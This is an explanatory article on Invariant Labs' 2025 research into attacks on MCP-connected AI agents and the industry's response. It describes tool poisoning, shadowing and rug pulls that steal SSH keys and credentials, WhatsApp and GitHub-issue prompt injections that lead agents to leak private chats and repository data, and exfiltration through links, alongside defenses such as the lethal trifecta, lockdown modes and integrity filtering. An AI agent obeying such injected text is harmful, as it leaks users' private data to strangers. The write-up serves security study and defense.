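# Reception and influence of Invariant Labs' MCP security research

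## What Invariant Labs disclosed in April and May 2025

Invariant Labs, a Zurich company, became an official spin-off of the university ETH Zurich in August 2024, as Fischer announced in *ETH Spin-Off* (2024). It sold security tools for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. The larger security firm Snyk bought it in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025).

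In the months before the sale, Invariant published a series of demonstrations in which agents handed a user's private data to a stranger. All of them used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024.

### Clients, servers and hidden instructions

Before MCP, a developer who wanted a model to read Slack messages or a company database had to write a separate connector for each. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic offered a single standard instead, with ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

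An MCP client is the program a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the coding program Cursor. It contains the model and lets it call tools. An MCP server offers those tools: one to send an email, say, or one to list recent chats. The word "server" is a little misleading here. As the software developer Simon Willison explained in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025), MCP servers are usually programs that people install and run on their own computers. (In stricter usage, which Hugging Face's *MCP Course documentation* follows, the user's program is the "host" and the client is a separate component. Willison and Invariant both use the looser sense.)

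Each tool comes with a description, supplied by the server, of what the tool does and when to use it. The client pastes this description into the model's prompt. Luca Beurer-Kellner, Invariant's chief technology officer, traced the whole problem to this step, because developers think of descriptions as passive labels but the model treats them as instructions.

That makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an AI system to score CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the system, has put invisible text in their CV ordering it to approve the CV for interview, and the system does so.

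Invariant did not discover this. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and other systems. They also foresaw an assistant that reads a malicious email, looks up personal data and sends it out. The weakness has lasted because a language model has no separate channel for commands. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

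### Tool poisoning

Invariant Labs' first disclosure, *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), introduced the term "tool poisoning" for indirect prompt injection placed in a tool description.

The company tested the attack on Cursor, using a server with a single tool, "add", for adding two numbers. The tool also took a free-text input called "sidenote". The tool's description contained instructions to read two files on the user's computer, copy their contents into the sidenote, and distract the user with an explanation of the mathematics. The files were Cursor's MCP configuration, which typically holds credentials for other services, and an SSH key, which is used to prove the user's identity to remote computers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read both files and sent their contents to the server.

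Cursor required the user's approval before the call, but its dialog showed only a simplified view, and the SSH key was not visible even in the extended view. To the user, the call looked like an addition. The current Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, which Cursor allowed. It also recommends that clients show the tool's inputs before the call, which Cursor's dialog did not fully do.

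The description printed in Beurer-Kellner's personal write-up of the experiment points to the public SSH key, which is safe to share, but his text and the company's notice both refer to the private key. Exposing the configuration file would have been serious in either version.

For the second experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to a trustworthy server that could send email and a malicious one that again offered a tool for adding numbers. This time, the malicious tool's description falsely claimed that, to avoid a delivery problem, the email tool had to send all messages to a certain address and name the real recipient in the body. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had typed a different recipient. Within the conversation, only the inputs to the email tool call revealed the switch.

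Invariant called this attack "tool shadowing", in which a description from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tools. It works because most clients join all the descriptions into one prompt, so the model reads the malicious text even if nobody calls the malicious tool. A user checking the log would see only the email tool they trust.

A developer can publish a useful tool, wait until people rely on it, and then rewrite its description. Changing a tool's description after the user has approved the tool is called a rug pull. Beurer-Kellner used this example to answer a frequent objection, that sensible people don't install malicious servers. Invariant Labs compared rug pulls to a known trick on the Python Package Index, a public library of software packages, where attackers upload a package and add harmful code later.

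Both of Invariant's experiments used Cursor, but in its notice Invariant also named Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier as susceptible, reasoning that the attack would work on any client that fails to check or display descriptions. Invariant didn't report how often the agent complied, so the experiments show that the attack can work, which is enough to worry about, but not how reliably it works.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

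Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined these techniques in one attack. The agent had access to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server whose tool supplied a "fact of the day". The user saw a harmless tool description and approved it. On its second launch, the malicious server replaced that description with one that shadowed WhatsApp's message-sending tool. The next time the agent sent a message, the message went to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached.

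Cursor again showed an approval dialog that looked harmless. The visible message was a short greeting, followed by a long run of spaces that pushed the stolen chats past the right edge of the box, which had no visible scrollbar. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have prevented the theft, because the server's code never touched WhatsApp. The agent took the chats and sent them out through WhatsApp itself.

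On 9 April Invariant added a second experiment to the post, which in hindsight is the more important one. It involved no malicious server. The attacker needed only the target's phone number and sent a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message, followed the instructions, and leaked the user's contacts. This took more effort than the first attack, because the original text failed and Invariant had to disguise the new text as the end of a data record. The company guessed that models give less weight to a tool's output than to its description. On the same day Willison, writing about the first experiment, asked what would happen if somebody sent such a message.

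### The GitHub case

The most debated of the disclosures, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), came out on 26 May. It concerned GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code in project folders called repositories. Invariant set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information. It then connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus.

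1. A stranger opens an issue, which is a public bug report or request, on the Pacman repository. GitHub lets anyone do this on a public project. The issue, which Willison quoted in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, praised the project and complained that its author deserved more recognition. It asked for a section about the author in the README, the project's introductory page, based on all the author's repositories and with a list of them. It added that the author was unconcerned about privacy.
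2. The owner asks Claude to look at the open issues in the Pacman project "and address them", in the wording preserved in the AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025).
3. The agent fetches the issues, comes to the stranger's, and acts on it. The GitHub server works with the owner's own account, so the private repositories are open to the agent, and it reads them.
4. The agent writes up what it has found and submits it to the Pacman project as a pull request, a proposed change to the files. The README itself stayed as it was, heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* pointed out, but anybody can read a pull request on a public repository.

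The pull request listed private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, and disclosed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. Invariant had created the repositories for the demonstration, so no real person was harmed.

The owner's request was harmless, but asking the agent to address the issues meant asking it to do what strangers wanted, within reason. The agent could not reliably distinguish reasonable requests from unreasonable ones. A human assistant given the same task would presumably have balked at publishing the salary.

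Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner would have had several chances to stop the attack. Invariant answered that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but it offered no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* supported the point, arguing that checking every call becomes a burden for heavy users of agents and that a confirmation protects only people who read the details.

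Invariant also emphasized the choice of model. Claude 4 Opus was very recent, and the company described it as highly aligned, meaning well trained to behave as intended, yet a fairly crude request worked on it. Invariant concluded that safety training can't anticipate what each organization needs to keep private, and that protection has to come from the system around the model. One successful attack on one model is weak evidence for such a general claim, though Invariant's reasoning doesn't depend on Claude.

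Invariant calls this a toxic agent flow, meaning a harmful sequence of tool calls triggered by indirect prompt injection, even when every tool is trustworthy. Each step in the GitHub case is ordinary for a programmer's assistant, but the order is harmful because the agent reads a stranger's text, then private files, and then writes to a public page. Two months later, Invariant Labs (2025) turned the idea into a method of analysis. Its software maps the sequences of calls that an agent could make and labels the tools by how trustworthy and sensitive their data is and whether they can send data out. It then scores the sequences that could end in a leak.

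### Malicious servers and untrusted text

Tool poisoning needs a malicious server, whereas the GitHub case needs only trusted tools and untrusted text. Most of the later debate depends on this difference, because it determines who can fix the problem and whether there is a "vulnerability" to fix.

Tool poisoning depends on a malicious server. A user can refuse to install it, a registry can remove it, and a client can warn the user when a tool description changes. These defenses don't address the GitHub attack, because the server came from GitHub and worked as its developers intended. The hostile text arrived through a public issue tracker, which has to stay open so that strangers can report bugs. The attack was possible because the agent had access to private data, read text from strangers and could publish, a combination Willison called the "lethal trifecta".

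Invariant Labs was not entirely consistent about this. Its post opens by announcing a critical vulnerability in the official GitHub server, but later explains that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub alone can't solve the problem with a patch. The second description is accurate, and heise online and DevClass both adopted it. By March 2026 the protocol's maintainers were reasoning similarly. On the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, they located the risk in the session, meaning the whole set of tools a user has combined, rather than in any single server.

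### What Invariant recommended

To counter tool poisoning, Invariant Labs recommended that clients show users the full tool descriptions and mark which parts are normally visible only to the model. It also recommended pinning versions by having the client store a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the approved description, and check it before each use, so that a rug pull produces a mismatch. To contain shadowing, it recommended limiting data flow between servers. Beurer-Kellner went further on his own site, suggesting that future protocols define a tool's abilities in a fixed structure and rely less on free text.

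Ten days after the notice, the company released a tool that did some of this. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presented a free, open-source scanner that finds the MCP servers on a user's machine, searches their descriptions for hidden instructions and references to other servers' tools, and uses hashes to detect changes. The scanner sends Invariant tool names and descriptions, which the company collected for research, but not the contents of users' tool calls.

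For the GitHub case, the company recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs and limiting it to one repository per session. Guardrails, its commercial product for enforcing such rules, could apply the one-repository limit automatically by comparing each call with earlier ones and blocking any that names a different repository or owner. In the Pacman demonstration, that would have stopped the agent as it moved from the public project to the private ones. The limit also prevents an agent from doing legitimate work across two repositories in one session. It can't easily be applied to WhatsApp, where the attacker's message and the private chats are in the same inbox.

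Invariant also advised continuous monitoring and again recommended MCP-scan, which now had a mode for inspecting traffic between agent and server. There is some reason to be suspicious when a company sells the solution to a problem it found, and Invariant's posts end with invitations to sign up. DevClass judged that tools of this kind "are not a complete fix either".

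## How Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" explained the GitHub case, and who disagreed

Willison had worked out most of his explanation of the GitHub case before Invariant published its findings. On 9 April 2025, writing about the company's first demonstrations, he warned against two combinations. The first is an agent that has tools to act on the user's behalf and also reads text from strangers, who can then operate those tools. The second, which he called "the other toxic combination", is private data, untrusted instructions and a means of exfiltration (sending private data to someone who should not have it).

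On 23 May Willison listed the same three conditions, still without a name for them, in a note on GitLab Duo, a chatbot for programmers that the researcher Omer Mayraz had tricked into leaking source code. Three days later, in his note on the GitHub case, he called them "the lethal trifecta for prompt injection". No earlier post in his archive of the subject, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, uses the phrase. He also treated it as new in *GitHub MCP exploited* (2025), a discussion on the programming forum Hacker News, where he wrote of "what I'm calling the lethal trifecta". In April he had worried about people combining several servers that each supplied one of the conditions, but GitHub's server supplied all three by itself.

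Willison (2025) gave the full definition on 16 June in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could steal data. By then the GitHub case was one example among many, and he listed fourteen older ones, going back to an attack on ChatGPT in April 2023. Invariant's work prompted him to name the idea and gave him a very neat illustration of it, but he would have had the theory anyway.

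Willison (2025) explained in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that he chose the name "lethal trifecta" because nobody can guess what it means. He said that people guess the meaning of a new term instead of looking it up. He had coined "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack that slips commands into a database through a text field. Many people thought it meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot, which is jailbreaking, a different problem. Developers who don't care about jailbreaking therefore ignored prompt injection too. "Lethal trifecta" prompts people to ask what the three things are. The name seems to have caught on with journalists at least, since The Economist used it in two articles within a week that September.

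### Why three capabilities are enough

The argument is that language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they can't reliably tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. Anyone who can put text in front of a model may therefore be able to operate its tools. If one tool reads private data and another can send data out, the attacker can have the agent pass the data from one to the other.

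Such an agent can be made to leak, though not necessarily every time, because models don't behave identically on each run. Willison speaks only of "a very good chance", but that is enough for an attacker who can keep rewording the message.

An attacker can get data out through images and links as well as email and pull requests. For example, the attacker can tell a chatbot to display an image whose web address contains the stolen data. When the image loads, the attacker's server records the address. A link with the data in its address works the same way when the user clicks it.

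Take away any one of the three and the theft fails. In the GitHub case there were three ways to do it:

- **Private data.** The owner could have given the agent access to the Pacman repository alone, leaving it nothing secret to publish.
- **Untrusted content.** DevClass reported a proposal to show agents only the issues and comments of people who already had permission to change the project. That would shut out the attacker, along with most of the strangers who report bugs.
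- **A way out.** The agent could have lost the power to open public pull requests without review. Willison usually recommends cutting this leg because it costs the least, but for a programmer's assistant, opening pull requests is a good part of the job.

Removing a leg of the trifecta is also harder than it sounds. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web-reading tool to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page Claude had already read, so that Claude could not make up an address containing private data. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this. Paul built a site of alphabetical links and told Claude to find the user's profile by following them letter by letter. In doing so, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer in the site's visitor log. Anthropic has since closed the gap. The case is consistent with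 the trifecta, because Claude could still send data out, but it shows that a competent company can easily think it has removed a leg when it hasn't.

### Theft, damage and the order of events

An agent that reads incoming email and can delete files, but can't send anything out, lacks one of the trifecta's three capabilities. By the rule it can't leak data, but a stranger's email could still make it wipe the disk. Willison said in his August talk that the trifecta is about stealing data, and that agents that can do damage without leaking are a separate set of problems. The catchier trifecta leaves out this case, which his first combination in April, tools plus untrusted text, had covered.

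In the same talk he praised a stricter principle from the paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger any harmful action. This protects files on disk as well as secrets, but it also rules out much of what people want agents to do.

Willison's trifecta is a set of capabilities, which a user can check by looking at the installed tools, while Invariant's toxic agent flow describes the GitHub attack as a sequence of calls. Invariant's notion is more exact, because an agent that posts to a public page and only afterwards reads a private file has all three capabilities, yet leaks nothing in that sequence. It is also broader, because Invariant counted running malicious code among the possible results. But finding the flows takes software, which Invariant was selling,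 whereas a person deciding whether to install another server can apply Willison's version in their head.

### The dispute over fault

Many programmers on Hacker News thought Invariant had discovered nothing. A commenter called losvedir blamed the token, the credential that lets a program use somebody's GitHub account. GitHub can issue tokens that only work for a single repository, and the attack would have failed with one of those.

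That is correct, and Beurer-Kellner, replying in the thread, agreed that people issue tokens with too many permissions. His answer was that they do it because they want general agents, which they don't have to unlock one repository at a time. Other commenters bore him out. One pictured a user facing twenty or thirty separate permission settings, giving up, and creating a token for everything; another admitted to having done so. Josh Mandel had tried Jules, Google's coding agent, found that it asked for access to every repository, and opened a second GitHub account just to contain it. (Somebody then pointed out a settings page that would have done the job.)

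The token argument also has a gap. The owner gave the agent permission to read private repositories and write to public ones, but never meant it to copy from one to the other. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point for companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorized to take there.

The commenter mirzap objected more bluntly, asking how this could count as an exploit at all, since an agent given a token for private data can use it. Another commenter complained that about 80% of the vulnerability reports at their job described an attacker taking over a program and then doing what the program was authorized to do. In the best reply, raesene9 pointed out that the attacker is a third party, not the person who granted the access, and can open an issue on a public project but has no access to the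 private ones. Others recognized a "confused deputy", an old name for a program tricked into misusing its legitimate powers by someone who lacks them. This seems decisive, because a stranger ended up with data that GitHub's permissions denied them, whether or not an experienced programmer would have been surprised.

Some commenters blamed the owner for switching off the approval prompts. Invariant had no figures on how people use those prompts, but Anthropic later produced some in a study that Willison reported in August 2026. While 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, the researchers replaced one of each tester's routine permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative at the time, and paid testers may take less care than people whose own files are at risk. Even so, the true refusal rate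 would have to be far higher for human approval to look like a dependable defense.

Tool poisoning had met a different objection in April, in the Hacker News discussion of *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*, an article by Elena Cross that drew on Invariant's attacks. The commenter anaisbetts wrote that a malicious server on the user's computer does not need to trick a model into reading the SSH keys, because it can "just....read the keys". This is right for a program that the user has installed and run with full access. But another commenter replied that a server can also run on somebody else's machine. Such a server has no access to the user's files and receives only what the agent sends. A user who adds a weather tool from an unknown company may not realize that the company can now ask the agent for the keys. The objection also does not apply to the GitHub issue or the later WhatsApp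 message, because the attacker ran no server in either case.

In the same thread, Beurer-Kellner and a commenter called wat10000 discussed whether anyone could fix the model itself. The commenter wanted an absolute distinction between what the user says, which the model should obey, and everything else, which it should not. Beurer-Kellner gave the example of a user asking an agent to install a software library. To be useful, the agent has to read the library's README and do what it says, so some outside text must work as instruction. The commenter replied that a README is information about how to reach the user's goal, and that unpacking an archive serves that goal while uploading the user's Bitcoin wallets doesn't. That is surely the right standard of behavior, but it requires the model to judge every instruction by its purpose, which allows a kind of error that a fixed separation would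 prevent.

Invariant had announced a "critical vulnerability" but then said GitHub's code was not at fault. heise online agreed, and said the user had been somewhat reckless, though not implausibly so. It also blamed MCP for neglecting security, citing its weak guidance on authentication, although authentication played no part in this attack. Willison had already written that such problems are not inherent to MCP and arise whenever a model with tools reads untrusted text. He criticized the protocol for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, which leaves critical security decisions to users who can't reasonably make them.

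At least one skeptic, kiitos, blamed GitHub, arguing that the server should never allow a session to mix public and private repositories. Another commenter asked how the server could detect this, since it receives separate calls without the conversation that connects them. The reply was that in that case nobody should be able to set up the server with access to both kinds of repository.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether "vulnerability" means a defect that one vendor can patch, which GitHub's server didn't have, or a way for a stranger to get at data they have no right to, which the agent, the token and the server created together. The two meanings can also overlap. In June 2026 TNW's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* covered a flaw in software that runs Anthropic's coding agent on GitHub projects. The fix included a new version, but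 also removing unneeded secrets and any tools that could send data out.

### Detectors and fixed rules

Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products sold as guardrails. Vendors boast of catching 95% of attacks, he wrote, but in web security 95% is a failing grade. By August he was calling 99% a failing grade too, because an attacker will keep trying until something gets through. For the same reason, he rejected an argument in The Economist that AI companies should copy Victorian engineers, who built extra strength into bridges because they couldn't trust the iron. Attackers deliberately look for the weakest point, whereas flaws in iron occur by chance.

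Willison and Invariant Labs disagreed less than the name of Invariant's product, Guardrails, suggests, because a guardrail can be either a detector or a fixed rule. A detector reads text and estimates whether it is an attack, while a fixed rule restricts what the agent can do regardless of the wording. Willison's percentages are about detectors, and Invariant reported that many off-the-shelf detectors missed its GitHub attack. The rule Invariant offered, one repository per session, compares the repositories named in successive calls, so nothing a stranger writes in an issue can change the result.

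The rule's own weakness is that it applies only to the calls its author thought to list. An agent that also had a general web tool could send data out that way, and somebody would have to write another rule to stop it. Part of what Invariant's scanner does, searching tool descriptions for hidden instructions, is open to Willison's criticism.

The 2025 evidence on detectors and similar defenses mostly supported Willison. His *New prompt injection papers* (2025) described a study by fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who attacked twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of these defenses were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The 500 participants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes defeated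 all twelve.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode the software screens the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. One of Anthropic's staff joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any such screening could catch an ordinary-looking instruction to download a package that turns out to be malicious. The result is still serious, and much better than he had led readers to expect from this kind of defense. But 720 failed attempts can't show that the next attacker will fail, and a fixed rule, where one is available,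 doesn't depend on the software catching every attack.

Willison was more positive about OpenAI's lockdown mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers, and the user loses some features. Willison approved because the limits are deterministic and don't depend on an AI system, which an attacker might also fool, to decide when to apply them.

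### At most two

In the May discussion of the GitHub case, the commenter miki123211 proposed a "cardinal rule of agent design" that in any one session, an agent may have at most two of three things: attacker-controlled data, sensitive information and a means of exfiltration. The comment doesn't mention Willison and appears to be an independent version of the same idea. Like Invariant's flows, the rule takes account of the order of events. Once an agent has opened a stranger's issue, the system should treat the agent as poisoned, and if the agent then reads anything private, it should lose internet access until its context is cleared. With this rule, nobody would need a separate token for each repository. The commenter added that MCP seemed to lack the means to enforce this, and that harms other than leaks need separate rules.

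Someone objected that agents doing an employee's work will need an employee's access, perhaps with a "boss" model to approve requests. The commenter replied that people differ and learn from being fooled, whereas only a few leading models are in wide use and every conversation starts fresh. An attacker can therefore test hundreds of versions of a trick and use the one that works against many companies.

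Five months later Meta published nearly the same rule in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which credits Willison's lethal trifecta and a rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Since 2019 Chromium's programmers have been allowed to combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta doesn't mention Invariant or the Hacker News commenter.

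Under Meta's rule, an agent working without supervision may have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

The main addition to the trifecta is "change state", which means altering something, such as a file or a booking. Willison welcomed it because it covered damage that his own version left out. He later objected that Meta's diagram marked the pair A and C as "safe", even though an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing anything private. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied, in a clarification that Willison added to his post, that B covers every sensitive system, not only private ones. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk".

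On that reading, the rule does cover the agent that deletes files. If the files matter, the disk is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. But the rule then depends heavily on somebody deciding correctly, in advance, which systems are sensitive.

Meta lets an agent change its pair partway through a session. The agent might browse the web with no access to anything sensitive, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, similarly recommends splitting the work into smaller tasks, each of which blocks at least one part of the trifecta.

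Some tasks can't be split to keep the three properties apart. In the Hacker News discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, the commenter ares623 suspected that much of these systems' value for ordinary people requires all three at once. For such cases, Meta calls for human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The commenter warned that approvers would rubber-stamp everything unless they had knowledge, experience and a light enough workload. Anthropic's 13.6% figure suggests that this risk is real. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm blindly and that some popular uses will be hard to fit into its rule. It hopes that other AI systems can eventually supervise instead, which would again rely on a model's estimate of what is dangerous.

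## What GitHub, Microsoft, MCP clients and registries changed

Invariant had written that GitHub alone couldn't solve the problem with a patch, but over the next year GitHub added several protections around its MCP server. The Pacman attack is a good test of them because it was so simple. A plainly worded issue on a public project was enough to leak personal information.

### Scanning for secrets and removing hidden text

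In August 2025 GitHub began scanning what agents send through its remote MCP server, which GitHub hosts. If a tool call involving a public repository contains a secret, such as an access token, the server blocks the call and gives the user a link to override the block. GitHub presented this as a defense against prompt injection, since a stranger's text might cause an agent to paste credentials somewhere public. According to GitHub's documentation, the scan now also covers private repositories under GitHub Advanced Security, a set of security features for companies.

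The scan would not have stopped the Pacman attack, because software can recognize an access token by its format but cannot tell from format that a salary or the name "Jupiter Star" is private. GitHub itself warned that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks". If the agent had copied a token from a private repository into the pull request, the scan should have caught it. In Invariant's first experiment, the SSH key went directly to the attacker's server, where GitHub could not scan it.

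In December 2025 GitHub added a filter to its MCP server, on by default, that cleans the text of issues and pull requests before it reaches the model. The filter removes invisible characters, hidden HTML attributes and the part of a code block that browsers don't display. An attacker can use any of these to send the model instructions that a person looking at the web page can't see. GitHub's example is a code block that appears to contain one line printing "Hello, world!" but hides a request for a list of the user's private repositories.

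That request is close to what Invariant's issue asked for, though GitHub didn't name Invariant in either announcement. The filter would not have stopped the Pacman attack, because the malicious issue was visible. The attacker didn't need to hide it, since the owner had the agent read the issues first. Removing hidden text does at least force attackers to use visible text, which somebody may notice.

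### Lockdown mode

The December release also added lockdown mode, an option that keeps outsiders' text away from the agent. When a user turns it on, the server checks whether each item's author in a public repository has push access, meaning permission to change the project's files. If an issue's author lacks it, the agent gets an error instead of the issue. The server also removes outsiders' comments from the discussions it passes on.

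This feature is nearly the same as an optional filter that someone proposed to GitHub in May, which DevClass called "interesting but crude" in its article on Invariant's attack. It is plausible that the attack led to the proposal and the proposal to the feature, but GitHub didn't make that connection in its announcement.

Lockdown mode should hide an issue like the stranger's, but it may not always do so. GitHub's June 2026 documentation includes the tool for reading a single issue among those that lockdown affects, but not the tool for listing a project's issues. In a copy of the server's code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the listing tool doesn't check who wrote each issue. The agent in the Pacman attack started by listing the issues, so if that list includes their text, the agent would have read the stranger's instructions anyway.

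Lockdown has another drawback, which is that it also hides legitimate bug reports. In its advice on automated workflows, GitHub suggests turning it off for agents that sort issues, plan work from them or detect spam, as long as other safety controls are in place. The owner in Invariant's hypothetical scenario wanted this kind of help, so the people most exposed to the attack have the strongest reason to leave lockdown off.

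Lockdown mode can also block more than it should. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a developer's test on a project where they were not a collaborator. The mode blocked an issue by an outsider, as intended, but also one by somebody the developer believed had push access. The error message showed that the developer's token had no permission to look up the issue author's status. This is inconvenient but errs on the side of safety, and an owner working on their own project shouldn't run into it.

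A more serious flaw erred in the other direction. NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers versions of the server from 0.22.0 until the fix in 1.1.2. It concerns installations where several people share one server over the web with lockdown turned on. The server made every lockdown check with the credentials of whoever had connected first. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, sets out what could go wrong:

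- The server compared later users against the first user's identity.
- It judged who had access to a repository by what the first user could see, so it might pass an outsider's malicious text to somebody else's model.
- If the first user's token expired, the checks failed for everyone until somebody restarted the server.

The advisory rates the flaw medium severity, 6 out of 10. The flaw wouldn't have mattered in Invariant's demonstration, which had only one user. Unlike the Pacman attack, though, it came from a defect GitHub could patch by itself.

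### Integrity filtering

GitHub went further in Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs AI agents automatically on a project. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes the method and doesn't mention Invariant. Every issue, comment and pull request gets a trust level based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Code that a maintainer has merged ranks highest, followed by material from owners and collaborators, other contributors, and finally newcomers. The project's owner chooses a minimum level, and the software removes everything below it before the model reads anything.

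Because the wording plays no part in this, rephrasing doesn't help an attacker. Maintainers can make exceptions. If a stranger reports a real bug, a maintainer can read the report and let the agent see it by adding a label or, with an extra setting, a thumbs-up. This makes it more useful to remove hidden text, since a maintainer might otherwise approve an issue without seeing all of it.

In public repositories, the filter in GitHub's Agentic Workflows has a default minimum of "approved", which keeps the agent from seeing strangers' content. An agent running under that default would not have seen the Pacman issue, but Invariant's victim was using Claude Desktop with the ordinary MCP server, which the filter doesn't cover. Somebody also still has to read the strangers' reports, which the owner presumably wanted the agent to do.

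GitHub Next built the filter on an older theory called decentralized information flow control, which would offer a better answer. In this theory, each agent and each piece of data carries integrity tags, which show how far to trust it, and secrecy tags, which show where it came from. An agent may write to a place only if that place's secrecy tags include all of the agent's secrecy tags.

In the Pacman case, an agent with permission to read a private repository would have that repository's secrecy tag. The public Pacman project has no secrecy tags, so the software would refuse the pull request, whatever the issue said. The agent could still read bug reports from strangers. The rule is less restrictive than Invariant's limit of one repository per session, because an agent could still carry information from a public project into a private one.

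GitHub Next has not turned this part on. The software records where private data goes but doesn't stop it, and GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

*GitLost* (Levi) describes how, in July 2026, researchers at Noma Security posted an issue on an organization's public repository and got GitHub's agent to reveal data from the organization's private ones. This repeated Invariant's attack from fourteen months earlier, against an agent that GitHub itself supplied. GitHub had launched Agentic Workflows only at the end of June, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in Numerama under the headline *« Les garde-fous de GitHub ne fonctionnaient pas comme prévu »* ("GitHub's guardrails didn't work as planned"). Either the default filter failed to block the issue, or the owner had lowered it so that the agent could answer the public and the remaining protections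 failed to prevent the leak.

### Giving the agent less access

The surest protection for the Pacman owner was a token limited to a single repository, which the skeptics had pointed to from the start. With that token, the agent might well have obeyed the stranger and asked for the private repositories, but GitHub would have refused. GitHub (2026) explained in January that with its newer "fine-grained" tokens, the MCP server still offers the agent every tool, but GitHub's own systems enforce the permissions. For older tokens, the server now hides tools that the token has no permission to use. That helps less here, because those permissions cover kinds of action and not particular repositories.

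The server also has an optional read-only mode, which would have let the agent read everything but not open the pull request. This mode also prevents the agent from making fixes. About 17% of users turn it on, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

### Microsoft and the changed description

GitHub's measures all deal with trusted tools that read untrusted text. Tool poisoning was more of a concern for companies that make agents. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, addressed tool poisoning four weeks after Invariant's first notice.

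Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) uses the term "tool poisoning" without crediting anyone, attributes "rug pull" to "some researchers", and doesn't name Invariant in its text. Microsoft recommended Prompt Shields, its own product, which detects malicious instructions and marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's. It also advised companies to verify every component before using it. A rug pull happens after that verification, and although Microsoft described the danger clearly, it didn't mention the fingerprint check that Invariant had proposed.

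By June 2026 Microsoft was giving full credit, describing the techniques as "first disclosed by Invariant Labs in April 2025". It added that defenders had observed them in 2026 against a growing range of companies' agents, though it gave no details of any victim. To explain the attack, Microsoft's incident response team used a scenario about a finance department:

1. The department builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's program for making custom agents, to help with suppliers' invoices. It connects the agent to a list of approved suppliers, to email, and to another company's MCP server that checks bank details. A manager approves that server, but nobody does a separate security review.
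2. Later, a developer updates the server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same. The description that the model reads now contains an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each request, supposedly to help detect fraud.
3. An employee asks an ordinary question about a supplier. The agent follows the new instruction and sends the invoices along with the request.
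4. The server returns a believable answer and passes the invoices to the attacker. The employee sees nothing odd, and with default settings there may be no alert.

This attack applies Invariant's adding tool example to an office setting and adds a rug pull in the second step. Microsoft acknowledged that in some configurations a changed tool description takes effect without new approval, so customers could still lack the check that Invariant had recommended fourteen months earlier.

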